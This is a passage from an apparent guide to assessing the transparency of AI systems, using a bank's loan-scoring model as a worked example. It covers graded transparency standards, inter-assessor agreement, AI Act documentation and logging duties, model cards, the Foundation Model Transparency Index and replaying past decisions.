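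Present-or-absent tests should produce less disagreement than indicators that use a word like "adequately", as the VDE's do, but they also prove less. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics. Developers can now attach a language model to almost any system and have it answer "why did you do that?", so having the function is weak evidence that its answers are good. The draft defines transparency as an honest transfer of information, which excludes false or deceptive explanations, but an assessor who only checks that the function exists will not detect them.

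Refused applicants are also hard to place among the five groups. They don't operate the system, and the draft's lower levels for the general public cover recognising that something is a machine and knowing what data it collects, neither of which helps someone contest a refusal.

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to say only that a system complies, and they want assessors to report the level for every group, with evidence. How high each level should be depends on a separate ethical risk assessment by the organisation.

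Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) start with the risk in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an AI assessment catalog published by the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. They set no universal levels because they hold that quality criteria depend heavily on what a system is used for. For example, software that analyses job applications needs different criteria from software that inspects car bodies.

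In the loan case, their procedure would start with the harm that poor transparency could do to applicants. The assessor would then analyse specific risks, such as an applicant never learning that the file contains another person's debts, and set objectives for reducing those risks. The next step would be to set criteria for achieving the objectives, like the three in the first table. The company and the bank would document their measures under four headings: data, the AI component, its embedding in the wider system, and operation. Recording the origin of each debt would be a data measure, and improving the refusal letter would be an embedding measure. Finally, the assessor would argue in writing whether the measures are good enough, first for each risk area and then for transparency as a whole. The risk areas include transparency for users and affected persons, transparency for experts, and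 auditability.

| Design | What the assessor judges | Form of the result | Source of the required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDE SPEC 90012 | Which graded description fits the system | Grade from A to G | Companies, users or authorities |
| IEEE 7001 | Whether a defined property is present | Level from 0 to 5 for each group | Separate ethical risk assessment |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Whether measures meet objectives set for this system | Written argument | The catalogue's own risk analysis |

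The Fraunhofer design is the best of these for deciding which criteria the loan model needs and how strict they should be. Its weakness is that it relies on a written argument. Two competent assessors may argue differently from the same evidence, and a buyer comparing five products would have to read five arguments. Grades and levels are quicker to compare, but only when the products were assessed under the same scheme.

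Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, in *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, compared seven documents, including the Guidelines, VDE SPEC 90012, a Fraunhofer guideline and the AI Act, and found that no two had a fully compatible concept of transparency. For example, only the AI Act and VDE SPEC 90012 clearly treated regulators as an audience. Four of the seven researchers later worked on a German specification on transparency, *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (Meyer-Vitali, Martin Pena and colleagues), which the standards publisher DIN Media issued in August 2026.

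### What evaluators do in practice

Most published evaluations of transparency are less exact than any of these designs. Karanxha and Ofem (2025), in *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reviewed 28 studies from January 2019 to July 2025 that introduced or applied a method for evaluating transparency. Their searches in five databases returned almost 60,000 results, but they stopped after ten irrelevant results in a row and assessed 542 articles, so they may have missed relevant studies.

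Nine of the 28 studies (32 per cent) relied mainly on checklists, one of which was ALTAI itself. Five used expert judgement or narrative analysis, four used the output of explanation techniques, and four used surveys. Only six produced an index, a score or a rating. Karanxha and Ofem conclude that checklists structure discussion but rarely quantify transparency in a way that others can reproduce. Only six studies involved stakeholders, such as clinicians, in the evaluation. Nine studies were about healthcare, while finance was underrepresented, so the bank has few examples to follow.

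Four of the 28 studies (14 per cent) explicitly mapped legal text to evidence, metrics and scoring. Karanxha and Ofem class the legal alignment of another 20 as partial or informal. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that only 19 of the 28 refer to any legal or ethical framework, but explicit mapping is rare whichever figure is right.

The bank could record the mapping in a row for legal duties in its table of criteria. The faithfulness criterion corresponds to the CJEU's requirement that an explanation cover the procedure "actually applied". The delivery criterion goes further than Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, under which applicants have to request the information. Without this row, a manager might drop the faithfulness criterion to save money, believing it was as optional as ALTAI.

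Organisations that use ALTAI also have to decide which questions apply to them. Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, worked through the list for SMIRK, a driver-assistance system still in development. They found ALTAI largely applicable but concluded that developers of such systems can skip specific parts about human agency and transparency. They recommended creating versions for different stages of the life cycle, adapting the list to different domains, and removing redundant questions.

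It can be sensible to skip some transparency questions for driver assistance, since a driver has no time to read an explanation before an emergency stop. That would not excuse missing logs, which an investigator would need after a collision. ALTAI lets each organisation decide which questions to skip, so a reader can't tell whether a skipped question didn't apply or would have had an embarrassing answer. Hauschke and Hildebrandt mark in advance which indicators an assessor may skip, and under what condition. The bank could likewise record "not applicable" as a separate answer, with a reason that another assessor can challenge.

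### Whether the indicator measures the right thing

An indicator is valid if it measures what the criterion states. The length of the refusal letter is easy to measure, but it is not a valid indicator of comprehension because a short letter can still be confusing. Applicants' ratings of the letter's clarity are a more plausible indicator, but they measure how well applicants feel they understand it. The planted-error test comes closer because readers have to use the letter. However, it measures whether people in a quiet room can find an error they know exists, while real applicants have more at stake and no hint that anything is wrong.

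*A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* derives four properties of a good explainability metric from the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act:

- Risk-focused: the metric reflects how well explanations let someone assess risks to the rights and freedoms of the people affected.
- Model-agnostic: it suits every kind of AI system that the law regulates.
- Goal-aware: it adapts to the needs of different audiences and works in all the high-risk uses in Annex III.
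- Intelligible and accessible: information about the metric is open, and others can reproduce its results.

The planted-error test does well on most of these properties. It concerns an error that could lead to someone being denied a loan, it would work with any model, and the assessor can write a different task for loan officers. It has trouble with the last property, being intelligible and accessible. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* says metrics that rely on human subjects are unlikely to have this property, because they can be expensive and hard to reproduce. Metrics that a computer can calculate from the explanation alone are easier to repeat, but many work only for one format, such as rules or lists of influential inputs, and don't account for what the reader wants to know.

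The paper found that only one approach, judging an explanation by the questions it can answer, might satisfy all four properties. Two of the paper's authors had developed the metric that represents this approach, and the assessment was qualitative, so independent tests would be stronger evidence than this result.

The list also omits truthfulness, which is a serious gap for the bank's purposes. The paper treats truthfulness as separate from explainability because an explanation can be wrong and still be of high quality. A metric could therefore have all four properties and still give a top score to a well-written letter with false reasons. Being model-agnostic matters for a European standard but much less for a bank that has one model to assess. The bank can accept an indicator that works only for decision trees if it gives a more accurate result.

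### Whether two assessors agree

A measure is reliable if different assessors, or the same assessor on another day, get the same result from the same evidence. ALTAI scores can be very unreliable; Tokas and colleagues reported widely differing scores for a single product.

Suppose two assessors independently judge 40 yes-or-no criteria for the loan system:

| | Second assessor: yes | Second assessor: no | Total |
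|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: yes | 22 | 6 | 28 |
| First assessor: no | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 26 | 14 | 40 |

The two assessors agree on 30 of the 40 criteria, or 75 per cent. But assessors who often say yes will often agree by chance. The first says yes 70 per cent of the time and the second 65 per cent. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would have said yes on 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5 per cent of the criteria and both no on 0.30 × 0.35 = 10.5 per cent, so they would have agreed on 56 per cent.

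Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.43

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so the assessors' agreement was less than halfway between chance and perfect. This is "moderate" by a common rule of thumb. The estimate is also rough because there were only 40 criteria. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.74.

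Kappa depends on how the answers are distributed. If both assessors had said yes on 30 criteria and disagreed on the other 10, with each saying yes to five of them, they would again have agreed on 75 per cent, but kappa would be about −0.14. With so few negative answers, there is little evidence of whether the assessors can recognise a failure. An assessment should therefore report the whole table alongside kappa. For grades from A to G, a weighted version of kappa is more suitable, because it counts a disagreement between A and B as smaller than one between A and G.

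High agreement between assessors doesn't make a criterion valid. Two assessors would almost always agree on whether the archive contains a letter, but both could miss that the reasons in the letter are false.

The ten disputed criteria are the most useful part of the exercise. The assessors may have read "specific to the case" differently, with one accepting "insufficient creditworthiness" as a reason and the other requiring a fact from the applicant's file. They can settle the difference by adding both examples to the criterion.

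The two assessors should save their original answers before discussing them, because reconciled answers don't show how reliable the criteria were. Genovesi and colleagues had at least two people rate each document and took disagreements to a group of at least five, who marked an item "unclear" if they couldn't fully agree. That is a sensible way to reach a final answer, but the initial agreement still needs to be measured. After rewriting the criteria, the assessors should test them on a fresh sample of files, since they will remember each other's answers from the first sample.

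## Checking the documentation

Once the criteria are ready, the assessor reads the documents first, because they contain the claims that the assessor can later check against logs and tests. For the loan model, these are mainly the software company's technical documentation and instructions for use.

### What an assessor reads

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider to write technical documentation before selling a high-risk system, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents under nine points, which the table paraphrases.

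| Point in Annex IV | Required content | Loan case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General description: purpose, provider, version, links to other software and hardware, user interface, instructions for use | Version 3.2, for personal loans of up to €20,000 |
| 2 | Design and development: main choices and assumptions, origin and preparation of the training data, human oversight, planned changes, cybersecurity, signed and dated test reports | Where the company got its loan records, and how it tested the 400 trees |
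| 3 | Capabilities and limits, including accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes and input data | Error rate for applicants under 25 |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Why the company counts wrongly refused applicants separately |
| 5 | Risk-management system | How the company deals with the risk of mixing up two people's debts |
| 6 | Changes over the system's lifetime | What changed between versions 3.1 and 3.2 |
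| 7 | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used in their place | List of standards |
| 8 | Copy of the EU declaration of conformity | Signed declaration |
| 9 | Plan for monitoring the system after sale | Yearly comparison of scores with actual defaults |

According to *The Venus score for the assessment of the quality and trustworthiness*, a paper on biomedical datasets, the documentation should also discuss possible biases in the data and how well the data represent the place and setting of use.

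The technical documentation is meant for regulators and whoever carries out the conformity assessment. Article 11 gives the bank no right to see it, so an assessor who works for the bank needs a contract clause that grants access. The bank does receive the instructions for use, which overlap with the technical documentation described in Annex IV. For example, both should cover accuracy for particular groups where relevant. The assessor should compare the two documents, because a weakness that the company reports to regulators but leaves out of its instructions is a serious finding.

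Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have had separate documentation duties since 2 August 2025. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models includes a model documentation form. The form has fields for the model's architecture and size, its licence and intended uses, the training process, the origin of the training data, and the computing power and energy used. Tick boxes show whether a field is for the Commission's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build the model into their own products. The AI Office and national authorities receive their information only on request.

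If the software company uses a language model to word the refusal letters, it should have the information meant for companies that build on general-purpose models, and the assessor should ask for it. This doesn't apply to the loan model's decision trees, which are not a general-purpose model.

### Model cards and datasheets

These formats come from two proposals by AI researchers. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, borrowing the idea from electronics manufacturers, who describe each component's properties in a datasheet. A datasheet for a dataset covers why and how the data were collected, what they contain, how they were cleaned and labelled, and which uses they suit. Annex IV uses the word "datasheets" for its description of the training data.

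Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with model cards, short documents about a trained model. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reprints the model card headings, which include intended use, training data, evaluation data, metrics, and caveats and recommendations. Under "quantitative analyses", developers report results for single groups, such as women or people under 25, and for intersecting groups, such as women under 25.

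*ES-Trace* (2026) notes that platforms such as Hugging Face, a leading website for sharing AI models, have since adopted templates based on both formats. The European Society of Radiology suggests in *Guiding AI in radiology* that providers use model cards to outline the key information in the instructions that Article 13 requires.

### Present, specific and true

An assessor can check whether each entry in these documents is present, specific enough to use, and true. People often confuse these three tests. The table applies them to possible versions of one entry in the loan model's file, the error rate by applicant group.

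| Entry | Present? | Specific? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about groups | No | No | Nothing to test |
| "The model performs comparably for all age groups." | Yes | No | Too vague to test |
| "With a cutoff of 10 per cent, version 3.2 would have refused 180 of 1,000 borrowers under 25 who repaid (18 per cent) and 990 of 9,000 older borrowers who repaid (11 per cent)." | Yes | Yes | The assessor can test it |

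Readers need every detail in the last entry to interpret the error rates. The model can wrongly recommend refusing someone who would have repaid, or approving someone who then defaults. A single error rate combines these two errors and can be misleading. If 5 per cent of borrowers default, a model that approves everyone has an error rate of only 5 per cent. The rates also depend on the model version and the cutoff. Without the counts, a reader can't tell whether 18 per cent means 180 people out of 1,000 or 9 out of 50.

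The entry should also identify the loans that the data came from. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't calculate the rate of wrong refusals from loans it granted on the model's advice. The company needs data on loans that lenders granted without using the model.

To check the entry, the assessor should first ask for the signed test report behind it and confirm that it covers version 3.2 and the 10 per cent cutoff. The assessor should then run version 3.2 on the 1,000 records of younger borrowers and count the scores above 10 per cent. A count of 180 confirms the company's arithmetic. However, the company may also have trained the model on those records, which would make the model look more accurate than it is, so the assessor should compare the record numbers with those in the training data.

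The assessor should then test the model on a fresh sample. Suppose the bank's archive contains 500 repaid loans to people under 25 from before it bought the model, and version 3.2 gives 130 of these borrowers, or 26 per cent, a score above 10 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 22 to 30 per cent). The company's figure of 18 per cent would be correct for its own test data but too low for this bank's young customers, perhaps because the company's records came from another region. The assessor should report both results and require the company to add the bank's figure to the file.

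Even this check is incomplete because both samples leave out people whom lenders refused at the time. The samples therefore represent only the kind of young applicant who used to get a loan.

This work could take days for one entry, while checking that an entry is present takes minutes. Studies that compare many companies or thousands of models therefore mostly measure whether entries are present, and sometimes how specific they are.

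### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the main quantitative measure of disclosure. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many uses, and the AI Act's term "general-purpose AI models" means much the same. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, published in December 2025.

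The index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators. Each has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. A company gets one point for every indicator it satisfies for its flagship model.

| Domain | Indicators | Example | Average points in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream (resources used to build the model) | 34 | Is the size of the training data disclosed? | 9.2 |
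| Model (properties, risks and release) | 30 | Are the model's risks evaluated before release, and the results published with it? | 13.8 |
| Downstream (use and effects) | 36 | Are there statistics on enforcement of the acceptable use policy? | 17.8 |

For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers asked 23 companies to report on all 100 indicators. Seven agreed (30 per cent, compared with 74 per cent in 2024). The researchers wrote the reports for six other companies themselves, using public information and an AI agent that searched for anything they had missed. For five of these six companies, the indicators on which only the agent found relevant information outnumbered those on which only the researchers did. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so the researchers reviewed everything it found.

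Two team members then independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The agreement rate is not corrected for chance. Every company received its provisional scores and had a week to send an initial response, which often led to further emails and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points.

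| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 | Researchers |
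| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | Not scored | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | Researchers |

The average score was 40.69, which the researchers round down to 40 in their announcement. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and satisfied all 34 upstream indicators, while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none of them. Wan and colleagues conclude from such differences that transparency depends mostly on how highly a company prioritizes it.

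Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat those evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data. Without a check for overlap, a reader can't tell whether a model has learned a skill or memorised the answers. The assessor of the loan model does this check by comparing record numbers.

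The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. One possible reason, according to Wan and colleagues, is that business customers take on some of the model's risk and need more information before they buy. If so, a bank may be able to get good documentation by making it a condition of purchase.

### Why the 2024 and 2025 averages are hard to compare

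The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and the researchers announced the result under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The announcement mentions that the criteria had changed, but only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Of the rest, 55 were new and 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones.

Some indicators became stricter. In 2024, a company could get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. Other indicators became easier to satisfy, since companies now had to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data instead of all of them. The overall effect of these changes on scores is hard to estimate.

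The set of companies also changed. Five of the 14 developers included in 2024 were absent in 2025. Those five had averaged about 63, while the four new companies that replaced them averaged 21.5. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell 6 points, from about 55 to 49, which is about a third of the overall drop.

How the researchers gathered information also affects the scores. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, and those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Companies that decline to take part may be more secretive, but a company that writes its own report can also disclose facts that outsiders could not have found. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 largely because companies started submitting reports that contained new information. Anthropic and Mistral stopped writing their own reports between 2024 and 2025.

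Individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline than the averages. In 2024, AI21 Labs stated that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither disclosed the equivalent information in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Transparency declined at several large companies, but a fall of 17 points overstates the change across the industry.

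No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026. The closest substitute is *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), which applied 24 of the 2025 indicators, all about the initial training of language models, to 41 releases from 17 model families. It used the same indicators throughout, so changing criteria don't affect its comparisons between releases. The average score was 8.9 out of 24. In 24 comparisons of neighbouring releases, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven.

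Islam and Zaman also found that an unchanged total can hide losses. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two releases of an open-source model, both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three indicators and lost three others, including the amount of computing used for the final training run. An assessor should therefore compare the documentation for versions 3.1 and 3.2 of the loan model entry by entry. One weakness of the study is that it did not measure how well independent scorers would agree, because ChatGPT proposed the scores and the two researchers then checked them.

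A transparency score can depend as much on the questions asked as on the company assessed. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, rated 39 models on 21 questions based on the AI Act's documentation criteria. The average was 26.9 out of 42, or 64 per cent. Two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models scored 31 out of 42, or 74 per cent, while the index gave Meta 31 out of 100 for Llama 4. These are different models, but the contrast is a good reason to quote transparency percentages only alongside the questions used.

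### Gaps in model cards

The largest studies of documentation cover Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022. Fewer than half had a model card, but those 32,111 models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The study used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

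| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Keywords show only that a section is present. When the researchers analysed the text, they found results in just 26.9 per cent of the evaluation sections, or about 4 per cent of all cards. Most of these results were averages over a whole test set, which can hide errors that affect a particular group. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 appeared to come from software that builds models and fills in part of the card automatically.

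*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) also graded depth of coverage in a sample of 100 Hugging Face cards. About 65 per cent mentioned safety evaluation and about 60 per cent mentioned bias and fairness, but often superficially. A test that checked only whether a topic was mentioned would have given the superficial cards full credit.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is a larger follow-up that covered 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The researchers used software to turn each model's public information into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into the model and what its developers documented about it. Every list had all the fields that the format requires, but the information users need about limitations and responsible use was often thin or missing.

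### Gaps in medical products

Poor documentation is not surprising on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model, including students and hobbyists. The results for approved medical products are more worrying. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) assessed 14 AI products for radiology that carried the CE mark, which manufacturers need to sell medical devices in the EU. All 14 belonged to a medium-to-high risk class, in which a wrong medical decision can seriously harm a patient.

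The researchers asked 55 questions about each product, 15 of them taken from ALTAI. They gave 1 point if the information was publicly available, 0.5 if it was partly available and 0 if it was not. Scores ranged from 6.4 to 60.9 per cent, with a median of 29.1 per cent. Eleven products had full information about their intended use, but seven had none about their training data. The section on ethics averaged 16.6 per cent, and no manufacturer had published a strategy for monitoring bias. Five products had at least partial results on fairness across patient groups.

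One researcher did all the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each manufacturer's website, so they may have missed some information. Fehr and colleagues also warn that the scores don't indicate whether the published information is correct. The scores also don't measure what manufacturers tell regulators and hospitals privately. The data date from January 2023, but *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* still describes the EU's public register of medical devices as unfilled and lacking details of what products do and how manufacturers validated them.

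Later studies in other countries found similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared by the US regulator, the FDA, and reports that 95.5 per cent had no published demographic data on the people the manufacturer tested them on. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 15.5 per cent of the public summaries for the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 gave race or ethnicity. None of the 20 Japanese-approved products in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* had complete information on ethnicity, sex and age for the study of the software's own performance.

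Without such data, nobody outside the company can calculate an error rate by group. Developers often leave out the entry that the assessor checks in the loan model's file.

### Do disclosure scores reward paperwork?

A company can raise its disclosure score without changing its model or its conduct. AI21 Labs gained 19 points while responding to its provisional scores. IBM formatted nearly all its answers like the examples the researchers had supplied. A company can also get a point for stating that it lacks certain information, such as the energy used in training, if it names the supplier that has it.

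Model cards can also be quick to write. For the study by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each took about 40 minutes and had nearly 600 words on average, so a long card is weak evidence that anyone examined the model closely.

The index also doesn't test whether statements are true. IBM disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build, and Writer put the cost of its model at $7 million to $8 million. Both companies received the point, although Wan and colleagues acknowledge that such costs would be very difficult for outsiders to estimate.

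However, nobody can check a fact that a company keeps secret. In the loan case, the assessor could show that 18 per cent was too low for the bank's young customers only because the company had stated a figure, along with the version, the cutoff and the counts. A company also takes a risk when it puts a precise claim in writing, because customers can hold it to that claim and the AI Act allows fines for giving authorities incorrect information.

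The index has also led to new disclosures. Sixteen companies had promised the US government they would protect their models from theft, but an earlier study found that 11 of them had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of the 13 companies described their security measures, some for the first time because of the index.

Some facts may be better disclosed privately. Google declines to publish how much computing power it used for training, arguing that the figure could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reconstruct the model. Those concerns don't justify withholding such facts from a regulator or from an assessor bound by a confidentiality agreement. A low public score therefore doesn't prove that the bank can't get the information, and the assessor should ask for unpublished documents before concluding that it can't.

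If the company still refuses, the assessor should treat the missing entries as failures, because the bank would otherwise be relying on claims that nobody can examine. A high score justifies much less confidence, because it shows only that there are claims to check. For the loan model, the assessor should give no credit for an entry merely because it is present. The assessor should verify every entry about errors that could cost an applicant a loan, and a random sample of the rest. If the rest of the file has 80 specific entries and three out of 20 drawn at random are false, an estimated 12 of the 80 are false, which is enough to justify sending the file back to the company.

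## Checking that decisions can be traced

A bank's technical documentation may describe version 3.2 of its loan model in general, but someone investigating a complaint about a refusal last March needs the facts of that case and evidence that they lead to the score the bank acted on. The most direct check is to reconstruct a sample of past decisions and see whether the results match the originals.

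### What the record must contain

| Item | Loan case | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The thirty values the model received, such as debts of €11,400 | The assessor has nothing to rerun |
| Data source | Stored copy of the credit bureau's report | Nobody can check whose debts they were |
| Model and software versions | Version 3.2, plus the software that converts the bureau's report into the thirty values | The rerun may use the wrong version |
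| Settings | Cutoff of 10 per cent | The score doesn't account for the refusal |
| Output | Sum of −1.8, score of 14.2 per cent, recommendation to refuse, reasons in the letter | The assessor has nothing to compare the rerun with |
| Human intervention | Which officer opened the file, for how long, and whether they followed the recommendation | Nobody can tell whether a person reviewed the case |
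| Time | 09:42 on 12 March, with the time zone | The assessor can't match the decision to the versions then in use |

The bank should store a copy of the bureau's report because a link to it would later show different data, such as updated debts. A version number is also weak evidence on its own, since someone can change a file without changing its version number. The log should therefore include a fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if even one character does.

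### Article 12 and the retention periods

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the three purposes of these logs: detecting risks and significant modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. Article 12 lists required contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

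Credit scoring has no such list. The software company could arguably satisfy Article 12 by logging faults, updates and changes in accuracy, and still be unable to reconstruct any individual refusal.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial services law keep the logs as part of the documentation required by that law, so the bank must also check that law's retention periods. An applicant refused in March may not complain until December, when a log kept for only six months would have been deleted.

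Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. None of these articles mentions a copy of the model itself. Eight years from now, an authority might be able to read how the company designed version 3.2 but find that nobody can run it. The bank's contract should require the company to keep a working copy of every version for as long as the bank keeps the logs.

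### Two unfinished standards

The draft European standard prEN 18229-1, dated May 2026, is the logging part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). For Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from automatic logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is narrower than traceability in the Guidelines, because it covers the system's conformity but not a person's need to know what happened in one case.

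Under the draft, the provider chooses a level of traceability based on the hazardous situations it has identified. If a situation could cause irreversible harm, for example, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, even when the interference is economic. A discriminatory refusal could therefore count as harm, and the assessor should ask the company how it classified that risk.

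The provider must also decide which events to log, and keep reassessing the choice. The draft groups events by what they help people do:

| Type of event | Example from the loan case |
|---|---|
| Events that help analyse hazardous situations | The software attaches two people's debts to one application |
| Possible substantial modifications | The company retrains the model |
| Events for monitoring after sale | More approved borrowers default than the scores predicted |
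| Events that help the deployer monitor operation | Officers suddenly override many recommendations |

An event can also be an expected change that doesn't occur, such as a nightly update from the credit bureau that never arrives.

CEN's draft takes some of its requirements from ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging. The version circulated for voting in November 2025, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists the time, source, event type, data and severity as possible parts of a log entry. Normal operation, automated monitoring or human oversight can trigger an entry, and the provider selects the relevant events according to risk. The requirement to make related entries linkable applies only where linking is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. The documentation must justify the criteria for logging and specify how the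 system handles failures, such as a full log memory.

According to VDE, ISO/IEC 24970 mainly requires information about errors: error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with context such as timestamps. But a wrongful refusal may produce no error message, because the software worked as designed. The assessor should keep the fuller list in the first table as the criterion, even if the company follows both standards.

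Neither standard had been published, according to the latest available listings. On 28 May 2026, CEN opened its enquiry, in which national members comment on the draft and vote. CEN lists the publication date as 30 May 2027, about six months before Article 12 applies to credit scoring. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, had reached its final draft by June. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed both standards as under development. In early December, the repository StandICT still labelled ISO/IEC 24970 a final draft.

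The European text may change little before publication. CEN and its sister body for electrical standards, CENELEC, decided as a temporary measure that AI standards can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, with any comments left for the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Once published, the standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the EU cites it in the Official Journal.

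### Replaying past decisions

A replay test checks the bank's records without relying on either standard. For the loan model, it has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of refusals from the archive of letters. A decision that never reached the log can't turn up in a sample drawn from the log. The bank should learn the case numbers only when the test starts.
2. Ask for each record, note the time, and check that every item in the first table is there.
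3. Rebuild the thirty values from the application form and the stored bureau report, using the conversion software from that date. Compare them with the values in the log.
4. Check the fingerprint of the stored model and run it on the rebuilt values, on a computer separate from the live system.
5. Apply the cutoff from that date, and compare the score and recommendation with those in the log.

Skipping the third step and feeding the logged values straight into the model would test the 400 trees but not the software that supplies them with data.

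The assessor should decide in advance how close a match must be, because computers may round numbers slightly differently. A reasonable rule here is that the scores may differ by at most 0.01 percentage points and the recommendation must be identical. Running some of the cases through version 3.1 is also useful, because if the older version gives the same scores, a match is no evidence of which version the bank used.

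Three indicators summarise the results:

- Share of complete records: the number of sampled decisions with every required item, divided by the number sampled.
- Share reproduced: the number of sampled decisions that the rerun matches, divided by the number sampled. Decisions with missing records stay in the denominator, since leaving them out would reward the bank for losing difficult cases.
- Time to reconstruct: the time from the request to a matching result. The assessor should report the median and the longest case, and count any decision that nobody could reconstruct as a failure.

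Suppose the assessor draws 300 of last year's 5,000 refusals, all of which the bank had promised to keep on record:

| Result | Decisions | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 285 | Score and recommendation match |
| No log entry | 4 | All four letters date from three days in May when the log storage was full |
| Input missing | 5 | The score is there, but a deletion tool removed the bureau data too early |
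| Wrong model | 4 | All four refusals date from the first week of September, before the company corrected version 3.2 and saved it over the old file |
| Wrong conversion software | 2 | Both applicants had joint loans, which a later update counts differently |

Nine records are incomplete, so 291 of the 300, or 97 per cent, are complete. The share reproduced is 285/300, or 95 per cent. The median reconstruction takes 20 minutes and the longest takes nine working days, because the company has to find an old file in a backup. That is still within the month the GDPR normally allows for answering an applicant's request for access to their data.

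The failure rate in the sample is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 8 per cent. Among 5,000 refusals, that range means the bank couldn't reconstruct its decisions about roughly 150 to 400 people.

### How much a clean sample proves

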